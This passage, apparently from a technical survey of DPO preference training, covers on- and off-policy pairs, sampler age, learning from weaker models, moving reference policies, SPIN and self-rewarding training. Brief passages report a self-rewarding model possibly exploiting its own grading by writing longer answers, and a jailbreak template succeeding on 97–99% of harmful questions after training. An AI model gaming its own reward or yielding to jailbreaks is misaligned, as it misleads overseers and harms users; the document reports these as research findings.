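The stage account has other weaknesses. A stage depends on the dataset and judge as well as the model, because changing either one can change the test's result. The account's measure of diversity is the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses during training. DPO widens that gap, so the measure only partly reflects the effects of the data.

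The test failed once, for Zephyr after an on-policy round. Zephyr's answers won 58% of comparisons, but UltraFeedback pairs then improved it more than on-policy pairs did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge. That explanation relies on a different judge from the one in the test. With another training loss, SLiC-HF, Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when an on-policy round followed an off-policy one, even though the test favoured on-policy data.

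### Mixing the two kinds of pair

Li and Khashabi trained two 8B models on the same number of pairs from each source and then on an equal mixture. One reward model labelled everything, choosing the best and worst of several answers for the on-policy pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model and prompts | Start | Off-policy | On-policy | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
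| Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Scores from on-policy and off-policy data differed by less than a point in every row. Mixing the two beat the average of their scores by about 6 points for Tülu and 3 for Llama, and the mixture also had the highest average score on eight other benchmarks. An equal split worked better than the other proportions tested.

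The overall difference is small, but the differences on individual tasks are larger. For Llama, on-policy training gave higher win rates on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0), but lower ones on creative writing (2.9) and recommendations (3.3). AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each category is small and the last two differences could easily be noise. Still, the two models had drifted in different directions despite having almost equal average win rates.

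The mixture may have succeeded partly because answers from many models are more varied. But the win rate fell when Li and Khashabi tried to make Llama's own answers more varied. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered it from 26.9 to 26.2, and asking the model for different answers lowered it to 21.4. Both changes also lowered the quality of the answers, so variety may help only when quality doesn't drop.

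They also compared ways of selecting UltraFeedback pairs. Keeping the pairs with the highest total reward usually worked better than keeping those most probable under the model (and so most like its own text), those with the largest reward gap, or those with the least similar responses.

### How old the sampler can be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how far the model that writes the pairs lags behind the model being trained. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own answers and copied the current weights to the sampler every 1, 5, 10 or 100 updates, or never. The run without refreshes used answers from the starting model, so no run trained on another model's text.

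For mathematics, the chosen response was a randomly picked correct answer, and the rejected response was a randomly picked incorrect one. For chat, a reward model picked the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected. Separate models were trained for the two tasks.

| Sampler refreshed | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
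| Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

In mathematics, a sampler up to 100 updates old worked as well as a fresh one, while never refreshing it lowered MATH-500 scores by about 5 points. In chat, never refreshing lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by 30 points, but refreshing every 5 or 10 updates was nearly as good as refreshing after every update. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, scores dropped at an interval of 10 updates with GPT-4o as judge but not with an older GPT-4. An interval of 100 made chat training unstable at the settings used. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts and went through them every 32 updates, so that interval covers about three passes. By comparison, each round in Sun and colleagues'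 experiments lasted about 480 updates.

These results seem to conflict with *SODA*, where refreshing the student's rejected answers during DPO made the final model slightly worse. But the chosen answers in *SODA* always came from the teacher, while Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed both sides of the pair. Their chosen responses improved along with the model, so the judge was still comparing two answers from a recent version of it. Fresh negatives may therefore help mainly when the chosen responses are fresh too. In Cai and colleagues' coding experiments, where the chosen answers were fixed, the original model's mistakes also worked better as negatives than the current model's. No study has refreshed each side separately in the same setting, so this explanation is an inference from different models and tasks. Some of Lanchantin and colleagues' runs also refreshed the reference policy along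 with the sampler, which is another difference from *SODA*.

Fresh pairs didn't prevent drift. Lanchantin and colleagues saw little likelihood displacement, but the model's next-token predictions became much more concentrated on a few options in mathematics, and its answers generally grew longer in chat. Training only on chat with fresh pairs also lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

Developers of large reinforcement-learning systems have a practical reason to tolerate older samples. Generating answers is slow, and waiting for the slowest one leaves expensive chips idle. In *asynchronous* training, some machines generate answers while others update the model, so the answers come from slightly older weights. Noukhovitch and colleagues applied this to learning from human feedback in *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* (2025). *Periodic Asynchrony*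 (2025) describes their method as online but off-policy.

*DORA* (2026) defines a sample's age as the number of model versions between the one that generated it and the one now in training, and sets an upper limit on that age. The limits that work vary widely. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with on-policy losses when the sampler is refreshed every 1 to 4 updates. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports stable training with samples 128 steps old, after changing the algorithm.

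*Importance weights* correct for the difference between the current model and the model that wrote the samples. Each sample's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. As the two models move apart, a few samples get very large weights. This reduces the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one sample has a weight of 10 and four have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 14² / 104, or 1.9, so the five samples carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones. To address this, Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls.

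Standard DPO has no importance weights and accepts pairs of any age, so these limits don't directly apply to it. An old sampler instead affects DPO through the content of the pairs. Old data isn't always a handicap in reinforcement learning either. The off-policy method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code.

### How two weak models can improve a stronger one

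Geng and colleagues showed that training on answers from models weaker than the student can work, so the quality of the chosen responses isn't all that matters. They call the difference in quality between the two responses the *delta*, and hypothesize that a model can learn from it even when imitating the chosen response would make the model worse.

Their experiment on bold headings, described earlier, is the simplest example of this. The Llama model being trained wrote both responses itself, following instructions to include exactly two or exactly three bold sections, and a program checked the counts. The increase from 5.9 to 81.1 headings per answer therefore required no text from another model.

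A simple model explains why training went so far past the three headings in the chosen responses. Suppose DPO can adjust only one number, θ, and an answer with n headings has its starting probability multiplied by e^(θn), before everything is rescaled to sum to 1. The margin for a pair is then

m = β · θ · (n_c − n_r)

where n_c and n_r are the numbers of headings in the chosen and rejected responses. With three preferred to two, the margin is βθ, so the loss keeps falling as θ rises. Nothing in the formula marks three as the place to stop. If the starting counts followed a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, θ = 2.6 would raise the average from 5.9 to about 79. With two preferred to three, the margin is −βθ and training lowers θ. With three on both sides, the margin is always zero and this part of the model has no reason to change.

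Imitation works differently because, in this simple model, it stops when the average number of headings matches the training answers. That fits the fall to 4.4 headings after imitating answers with three, and to 2.9 after imitating answers with two. It doesn't fit another control, where imitating answers with nine headings raised the average to 24.6. Still, the main difference is that imitation depends on how many headings the chosen answer has, while DPO depends on whether the rejected answer has more or fewer.

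### From headings to general ability

Response quality is harder to isolate than headings. In one test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own most likely answers to those of a 3B Llama model. The model could already write the chosen responses, so imitating them should have taught it nothing. Imitation lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3 and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The ratio formula predicts the same direction, though a gain of 0.4 points is only modest support.

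Training on pairs in which both responses came from weaker models gave larger gains. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training Llama to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average score from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 59.0.

Their full recipe starts from Tülu 3's 8B SFT model, which averages 57.2 over eleven benchmarks:

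| Training pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs, with GPT-4o as judge | – | 63.0 |

GPT-4o's labels matched about 80% of the size rule's labels in the best of the three datasets, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average (62.9). In some pairs, only the larger model got the answer right. In others, it gave more detail or showed its reasoning where the smaller model wrote only a result. The rejected answers were also longer on average, probably because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

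Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, to see how large the delta needs to be. Performance rose with the difference in quality up to a gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped little once they came from a model about as good as the student.

Another comparison in these runs uses the 72B model's answers as the chosen responses throughout and varies only the rejected ones. Rejecting answers from the 14B or 32B model left the student worse than before DPO, but rejecting answers from any smaller model didn't. Geng and colleagues suspect that the 14B and 32B answers were so much better than the student's own that making them less likely discouraged good behaviour. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during these runs. Although the learning rate and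 β were tuned separately for each dataset, this is fairly direct evidence that a poor choice of negatives can turn a gain into a loss.

### Why the teachers' errors can cancel

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, where a model is a list of weights that sorts inputs into two classes. Its accuracy depends on the angle between its weights and the ideal ones. Training towards one teacher's labels and away from another's moves the student, on average, along the difference between the teachers' weights. This first improves the student if

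(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_0²) > α_0 · N

Here α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles for the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. N measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors.

If a student has 80% accuracy and its teachers have 70% and 60%, their cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The left side is then roughly 0.28 × 0.35, or 0.10, so the condition holds if N is below 0.12. With thousands of weights, errors in random directions rarely line up even that much. Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student once there are more than 2,000 weights. Training for too long can still do harm, because the teachers' errors build up along with the useful signal.

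Real language models' errors aren't random, so if the larger model has a bad habit that the smaller one lacks, a student trained on their pairs learns that habit too. For example, Qwen2.5-3B is easier to persuade to give harmful answers than Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the student trained on their pairs became easier to persuade as well.

### Right and wrong answers in either order

In mathematics, whether the chosen and rejected answers are correct may matter less than expected. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used a 4B Nemotron model to write both responses to 3,500 problems, then trained an 8B Nemotron model on the pairs with DPO. It tested all four combinations of right and wrong answers as the chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, including when the chosen answers were wrong and the rejected answers were right.

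Correctness therefore explained at most 1.1 points of difference between the runs. The improvement with reversed labels is harder to explain, since reversing the pairs had lowered the average score in Geng and colleagues' test. Perhaps the chosen solutions in all four datasets had some other advantage, such as clearer reasoning. Squeezing could also explain the improvement, since the student already solved most problems of this kind. It may have helped in Cai and colleagues' coding runs too.

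## Repeated rounds and the moving reference policy: theory and tests

In iterative DPO, each round's model generates the responses for the next round and usually becomes that round's reference policy too. A developer can also change only one of these, either by pairing new responses with the original reference or by reusing a fixed dataset while updating the reference to the latest policy.

### A model of the loop

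Chen and colleagues analyse the loop in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, for one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the training recipe. The first, α, sets how closely the reference follows the current policy π_t:

π_ref ∝ π_t^α · π_base^(1−α)

Here π_base is a fixed model, such as the SFT model. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 it is always the latest policy. The second number, λ, is the on-policy share of the sampler μ:

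μ = λ · π_t + (1 − λ) · π_old

where π_old is a frozen earlier model or a fixed dataset. The sampler writes both responses in each pair and a judge labels them, so λ sets the age of the chosen and rejected responses together.

Most of the analysis uses Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains toward a fixed margin. Its loss for one pair is

( log [π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)] − log [π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)] − b/2 )²

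The update strength b corresponds to 1/β in DPO, so a larger b lets the policy move further from the reference. The paper calls b "β", but raising it has the opposite effect to raising DPO's β. Suppose the judge prefers one response to another 75% of the time. Three quarters of the pairs pull the difference in log-ratios toward b/2 and one quarter toward −b/2, so the loss is lowest at the average, b/4. Even if one response always wins, the difference stops at b/2, whereas in DPO it would keep growing.

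With any number of responses, the solution is

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( b · w(y) )

where w(y) is the average win rate of y against responses from the sampler. At b = 10, a response with a 60% win rate gains a factor of 2.7 over one with 50%. DPO has no such formula for general preferences, but Chen and colleagues reach similar conclusions about it by a less direct route.

Let r be the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. Each round changes it to

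r_next = α · r + (1 − α) · r_base + b · (difference in win rates)

If the difference in win rates stays at g, r settles at r_base + b·g / (1 − α). With α = 0.9, many rounds have ten times the effect of a single round. With α = 1, every round adds another b·g and r grows without limit.

### Consistent preferences and concentration

Preferences are *strongly transitive* if the responses can be ranked so that the judge's preference never gets weaker as the gap in rank grows. Every Bradley–Terry judge meets this condition. For such judges, with slightly stricter conditions to rule out ties, Chen and colleagues prove that at α = 1 the policy ends up putting all its probability on the top response. Below α = 1 every response keeps some probability, but after enough rounds the top response has a share of at least

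1 − 1 / ( exp[ bλδ / (2(1 − α)) ] − 1 )

where δ measures how clearly the judge separates neighbouring responses when it compares them with the old data. For a given δ, the policy comes close to a single response as bλ/(1−α) grows.

This is only a lower bound, and δ contains a factor of 1 − λ. The bound is therefore uninformative both when all the samples are on-policy and when none are. The policy can still concentrate in both cases, because the update rule gives a limit that depends on b/(1−α) whatever the value of λ.

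An example separates the two influences. Take three responses with Bradley–Terry scores one point apart. All three start with equal probability, the old samples are an even mixture, and b = 2. After ten rounds of the exact update, the best response has these shares:

| | Old samples (λ = 0) | Current model's samples (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference (α = 0) | 47.5% | 47.7% |
| Reference reset every round (α = 1) | 98.3% | 98.9% |

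Resetting the reference causes nearly all of the concentration, and fresh samples speed it up a little. The best response's win rate is 20 points above the second's against an even mixture of opponents, and 23 points above it against the best response itself. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, in a single round of IPO and under certain conditions on the preferences, a sampler that favours higher-ranked responses widens the gaps between them.

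They conclude that mixing in old data can't prevent concentration in the long run, because repeated rounds "geometrically" dilute the influence of any fixed source. That explanation fits the starting policy, whose influence on r shrinks by a factor of α each round, better than it fits the old data, which make up the same share of the samples in every round. Old data fail to stop the concentration because the judge ranks the responses in the same order whichever opponents they face. A fixed reference does limit the concentration as long as α is below 1, because its log-ratios remain in the sum at full strength, but the policy may still end up close to a single response.

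For DPO with a Bradley–Terry judge, the ideal solution does not depend on the sampler. Each round reweights the policy by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is now the judge's score, so t rounds, with the reference reset after each, aim at the same policy as a single round with β divided by t. Three rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β ≈ 0.033. If real training behaved this way, resetting the reference would just be a slower way to lower β.

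### Cyclic preferences and oscillation

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a, and the base reference and the old samples are evenly split among the three. An even split is a resting point for the policy, but it may not be stable. If A becomes slightly more common, the sampler produces more of it, and C's win rate rises because C beats A. Once C is common, B gains, and once B is common, A gains again.

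Near the even split, each round rotates the deviation and multiplies its size by √(α² + a²b²λ²/3). Chen and colleagues therefore find that the policy keeps oscillating if

α² + a²b²λ²/3 > 1

With a = 0.3, each response beats the next 80% of the time. If α = 0.9, oscillation starts when bλ exceeds about 2.5. This corresponds to b ≈ 2.5 with fully on-policy sampling and b ≈ 5 when half the samples are old. At the threshold, one full cycle takes about 14 rounds. Keeping the original reference (α = 0) raises the threshold to 5.8, while resetting it fully (α = 1) lowers it to zero.

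Old data help here by weakening the feedback from the policy to the sampler. Without on-policy samples the condition can never hold, so the policy can oscillate around the even split only if new responses are sampled from it. Concentration on one response doesn't require resampling, only a reference that follows the policy.

A second theorem guarantees convergence to a single policy, for any preferences and any starting point, if

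α + (bλ/2) · N < 1

N measures how strong the preferences are overall. It is the spectral norm of the win-probability table after subtracting ½ from each entry. In the example N is about 0.52, so the theorem guarantees convergence only when bλ is below 0.38. When bλ is between 0.38 and 2.5, small deviations die out, but the theorem doesn't cover large ones.

The guarantee becomes very weak for longer lists of responses. With K responses, N can be as large as (K − 1)/2, so with 101 responses and a fixed reference, the worst case requires bλ below 0.04. A language model can write far more than 101 answers to a prompt, so the theorem is more useful for showing which settings make training steadier than for choosing their values.

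### Simulations with real ratings

Chen and colleagues also ran the update formula on ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset that scores answers on several qualities. They used four answers per prompt, and for each pair they picked a quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. This produced 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones.

They ran 3,000 rounds on each set, starting from equal probabilities. On the cyclic sets, the policy's swings grew on average as either α or bλ increased, though their size varied a lot from set to set. On the transitive sets, increasing either one brought the final policy close to always choosing a single answer.

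The simulations used no language model. Each policy was a set of four probabilities, and each round used the formula's exact solution, with no sampling noise or early stopping. Real recipes also run for a handful of rounds, not thousands. Concentration looks like a more practical concern than cycles because cycles were rare, even though comparing different pairs on different qualities makes them more likely.

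### When only the rejected responses are old

Because the model uses one sampler for both sides of the pair, it can't show what happens when only the rejected responses are old. The ratio formula for rule-labelled pairs gives an indication. Suppose every chosen response comes from the current model π_t and every rejected one from the initial model π_0, with no judge. The target of the next round is then

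π_next ∝ π_ref · (π_t / π_0)^(1/β)

At β = 1 with the initial model as the reference, the target is π_t itself, so the policy doesn't change. If the reference is π_t instead, every log-ratio between the policy and the initial model doubles each round. For a model that wrote verbose answers 30% of the time at first and now does so 40% of the time, the target rates for the next three rounds would then be 51%, 72% and 94%.

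With a smaller β, drift grows by a factor of 1/β per round even when the reference stays fixed, compared with 1 + 1/β when the reference resets. If the current model wrote both responses and there were again no judge, the two sources would cancel and the target would be the reference. A judge changes the calculation because it can reject a verbose answer whichever model wrote it.

### Guarantees for self-rewarding training

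In *self-rewarding* training, the model also judges its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified version of this training can steadily improve a model that starts out poor. In this version, the current model writes both responses, scores them by the log-probability it assigns them, and serves as the next reference. In the terms used above, α and λ are both 1.

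Their measure of the starting model is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely response to a prompt. They call it the *policy condition number*, κ. If the model gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 tokens, the full response has a probability of 0.9^100 and κ is about 38,000. A round counts as a failure on a prompt if the most likely response ends up with a probability of ½ or less. For the hardest problems, the failure rate after one round is at least on the order of

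√( κ · log|Π| / n )

where n is the number of training examples and |Π| the number of policies the model could represent. With n near 38,000, one round can't reliably succeed. Over several rounds, however, the influence of the initial κ fades exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The guarantees assume that the model can represent the ideal policy. They also assume that, on every prompt and in every round, the most likely response keeps at least a minimum probability and a minimum lead over the next most likely response. This second assumption already includes some of the stability that the analysis is meant to explain.

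More importantly, success here means confidence, which isn't the same as quality. With log-probability as the reward, an ideal round raises each probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results so they sum to 1. If that power is 2, a response with a probability of 50%, against rivals at 30% and 20%, rises to 66%, 87% and 98% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. Chen and colleagues describe this concentration as collapse. It helps if the model's most probable answer is usually right, but it also reduces the contrast between two sampled answers, as happens in some real self-rewarding runs.

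### How strongly the reference should hold

Some experiments change the reference while keeping the preference pairs fixed, which removes any effect of resampling. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7B models on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs for up to three epochs, with each model's starting point as its reference. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

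| β | Mistral-7B | Tülu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the usual 0.1, but the safe range below it was narrow. Mistral got its best score at β = 0.01, while Tülu fell below its starting score at the same value.

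Weakening the constraint toward the reference also changed the direction of drift. A few tokens shifted far more than the rest, and among the common ones the token that ends an answer lost the most probability, so answers got longer. Mistral's average length rose from 205 to 359 at β = 0.01. When Liu and colleagues dropped the reference from the loss, the length reached 745 and the best win rate was only 12.8. The training pairs were the same in both cases, so the strength of the reference constraint can affect traits such as verbosity, as can the choice of negatives.

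They also replaced the reference with a stronger model, choosing the best β for each combination:

| Model in training | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tülu-2-7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each model improved with a reference from its own family and got worse with one from the other family (Tülu 2 is built on Llama 2). Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be similar to the model being trained. Some of the gain may come from imitating the reference. Mistral did best at β = 1, a hundred times the best value when it served as its own reference, and a β that large keeps the training target close to the reference. Mistral's win rate of 20.3 is almost the same as the reference model's own 20.6.

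### Moving the reference while the pairs stay fixed

Resetting the reference should be equivalent to lowering β if a Bradley–Terry judge labels the pairs and each round reaches its minimum. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) provide a way to check this in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. Their method, Trust Region DPO, updates the reference during one pass through a fixed dataset. A *hard* update copies the current policy into the reference after every set number of steps. A *soft* update blends the policy's weights into the previous reference at every step, so no fixed model permanently keeps the policy close to it. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is closest to α = 1 with a delay, and λ = 0.

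A reset returns every pair's margin to zero and its weight to one half, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing again push the model strongly away from the same rejected responses.

The effect of frequent resets depended on the setting. The first column below compares a Pythia-2.8B model with ordinary DPO on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as judge. The second gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an SFT-only 8B Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback.

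| Steps between resets | Pythia: wins / losses against DPO (%) | Llama 3: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No resets (DPO) | – | 18.2 |
| 16 | – | 26.4 |
| 32 | – | 27.7 |
| 64 | 29.6 / 51.0 | 24.3 |
| 128 | 39.8 / 40.0 | 21.7 |
| 256 | 41.0 / 35.0 | 20.3 |
| 512 | 41.8 / 34.2 | – |
| 1,024 | 42.8 / 34.6 | – |

Resetting the reference policy every 64 steps clearly hurt Pythia and helped Llama. Pythia did best with one or two resets in about 1,250 steps, while Llama did best with about 14 in 480. Training became unstable when resets were fewer than 16 steps apart. The size of Llama's gain is a little uncertain because its DPO score comes from an earlier study whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues copied.

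Soft updates gave similar improvements at their best settings, with Llama reaching 27.3. This is hard to reconcile with Pythia's results. Blending 60% of the policy into the reference at every step worked well for Pythia, but it keeps the reference less than one step behind on average. If only the reference's age mattered, this setting should have done worse than resetting the reference every 64 steps.

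The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which trained on pairs of its own answers, sampled once before training. It scored 40.3 with DPO, 42.8 with hard updates and 43.5 with soft ones. That is a gain of about 3 points, compared with 9 for the model trained on UltraFeedback. A moving reference may matter less when the pairs start out on-policy, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct had also gone through far more training beforehand.

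Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether a lower β would do just as well by comparing runs that had moved equally far from the SFT model, as measured by KL. Ordinary DPO at β = 0.01 moved as far as Trust Region DPO at β = 0.03, but GPT-4 rated the Trust Region models higher for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Lowering β and updating the reference policy, which are equivalent in the ideal case, therefore gave different results in practice.

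At the same distance, both the chosen and rejected responses were more probable in the Trust Region runs than in the DPO runs, so less probability had shifted to text outside the pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that preventing this shift matters more than making rejected responses as unlikely as possible. They attribute the shift to the loss flattening as margins grow, which makes it hard for a run to recover once the chosen responses have begun to lose probability.

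This is encouraging for anyone worried about squeezing, but going by the weights alone, resets should make squeezing worse, because they bring a rejected response back to full weight after it has become improbable. The higher β may have helped by letting weights shrink sooner between resets, and the small number of resets in the best Pythia runs may also have helped.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also cites a study of a variant called M-DPO in which a moving reference beat a fixed one. But a moving reference didn't help in Gorbatovski and colleagues' safety test, where one well-chosen jailbreak template worked on 97% of harmful questions after DPO and on 98–99% after Trust Region DPO.

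### Merging earlier models into the reference

A reference that follows the policy also inherits its mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested this over three rounds with a 3B Llama model. After each round, the current model wrote new answers, a reward model ranked them, and the experimenters swapped the labels on 10% of the pairs to imitate noisy preferences. For the second and third rounds, they compared three references: the previous round's model, a plain average of the parameters of the models so far, and a weighted average. The coefficients of the weighted average came from minimizing a preference loss with a penalty for relying on a single model.

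All versions start from the same first round, in which the model won 56.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Reference | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous round's model | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Plain average | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Weighted average | 62.9 | 68.4 |

With the previous model as reference, the third round reversed part of the second round's gain. The drop was larger on UltraFeedback prompts, which the model hadn't trained on, with the win rate falling from 57.4% to 51.1%. Averaging prevented the decline, which fits Chen and colleagues' advice to base the reference on something older than the latest policy.

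Label noise caused the decline in ordinary iterative DPO. With correct labels, its win rate rose each round, from 58.2% to 62.0% to 63.9%. The weighted average still did better with correct labels, reaching 70.8%, so its advantage can't come only from filtering out bad labels. When 70% of the labels were wrong, both methods got worse each round, as expected.

Fu and Xue didn't test a version that kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, so their results show that using an averaged reference works better than using the latest model, but not that either works better than a fixed reference. Each version also generated its own pairs after the first round, so changing the reference in round two changed both the chosen and the rejected responses in round three. Measuring how much of the later difference came from the pairs would require giving all the versions the same new pairs each round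 and comparing them with runs that generated their own.

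## Training runs over several rounds: self-play, self-rewarding and old-policy negatives

Two methods from January 2024 set the pattern for training a model over several rounds on its own output. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) always rejects the model's answer in favour of one from a dataset. Self-rewarding training has the model write both answers and decide which is better. A 2025 variant, temporal self-rewarding, reuses the initial model's answers as rejected responses, making it the most direct multi-round test of old-policy negatives.

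### Self-play against dataset answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method for developers who have good answers but no preference labels. In each round, the current model generates the rejected answer to every prompt and also serves as the reference model. The loss is the same as DPO's, but the dataset's answer is always treated as the preferred one, so no judge is needed.

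Since one model supplies both the reference and the rejected responses, the ratio formula gives the next round's target as

π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y) · [π_data(y) / π_t(y)]^(1/β)

The SPIN paper proves that if the model matches the dataset, every ratio is 1 and training stops pushing the model. It also proves that for any other policy, some value of β would still change that policy. Both results assume that the model can represent the dataset's distribution.

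That doesn't guarantee that training gets there. According to the formula, each round multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the dataset's by 1 − 1/β. Suppose 50% of the model's answers and 60% of the dataset's are verbose. At β = 2, the gap halves each round, and the model's share rises to 55%, then 58%, then 59%. At β = 1, it reaches 60% in one round. At β = 0.5, it overshoots to 69%, falls back to 50% and keeps alternating between the two. At β = 0.1, it jumps to 98% and then falls almost to zero. Chen and colleagues note that a larger β makes training more stable as the model approaches the dataset.

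The SPIN experiments started from a 7B Mistral model already trained to imitate the UltraChat dialogues. OpenAI's chat models wrote the target answers in this dataset, although the paper describes SPIN's targets as human. Using 50,000 of the prompts, SPIN raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 60.8 in the first round, 62.1 in the second and 63.2 by the fourth. Two more epochs of plain imitation added less than a point, and training longer in the first round never matched the second round's score.

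New negatives therefore seem to have helped, although from the second round on, half of the rejected answers were one version old because the training set also kept the previous round's pairs. Each round also lasted two epochs with fixed samples, so on-policy pushes would cancel only at the start of the round.

SPIN did much worse when Wang and colleagues ran it as a baseline for temporal self-rewarding, using Llama-3.1-8B and β = 0.1. The model's answers got longer in the first round, shorter in the second, longer in the third and shorter in the fourth. Repeatedly overshooting the target would produce this pattern, but it is only one possible explanation, because real training stops far short of the formula's solution and each round used new prompts.

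They also ran a version that rejected the lowest-scoring of several answers from the current model instead of an unfiltered one. Both versions used the dataset's answers as the chosen responses. Lengths alternated in the same way, but the win rate was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher in every round, so picking worse negatives helped slightly.

### Self-rewarding training

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used no dataset answers after the initial fine-tuning. They first taught Llama 2 70B to follow instructions and grade answers, using about 4,800 examples. In each later round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model being trained wrote four answers to each. It graded every answer three times on a five-point scale and averaged the grades. The best answer became the chosen response and the worst became the rejected one, and ties were discarded. DPO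 on these pairs produced the model that wrote and graded the next round's answers.

| | After initial fine-tuning | After one DPO round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions (%) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

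The win rate doubled, and the model's rankings of other people's answers came slightly closer to human rankings. But its own answers became more than twice as long, and it scored a few points lower on science and mathematics. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the win rates and that they hadn't established whether the model was exploiting flaws in its own grading. The grading instructions give a point for answering "directly and comprehensively", which may have favoured longer answers.

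They also tried adding only the model's good answers to the training data, with nothing rejected. This didn't help, while preference pairs did.

### The shrinking gap between chosen and rejected answers

When the chosen and rejected answers both come from the same improving model, the rejected answers improve along with the chosen ones. Wang and colleagues measured this in ordinary self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o-mini to score the pairs. Over four rounds, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

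They argue that this makes the training signal vanish. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the bracket in the DPO gradient:

‖∇log π(y_c) − ∇log π(y_r)‖ ≤ C · ‖h_c − h_r‖

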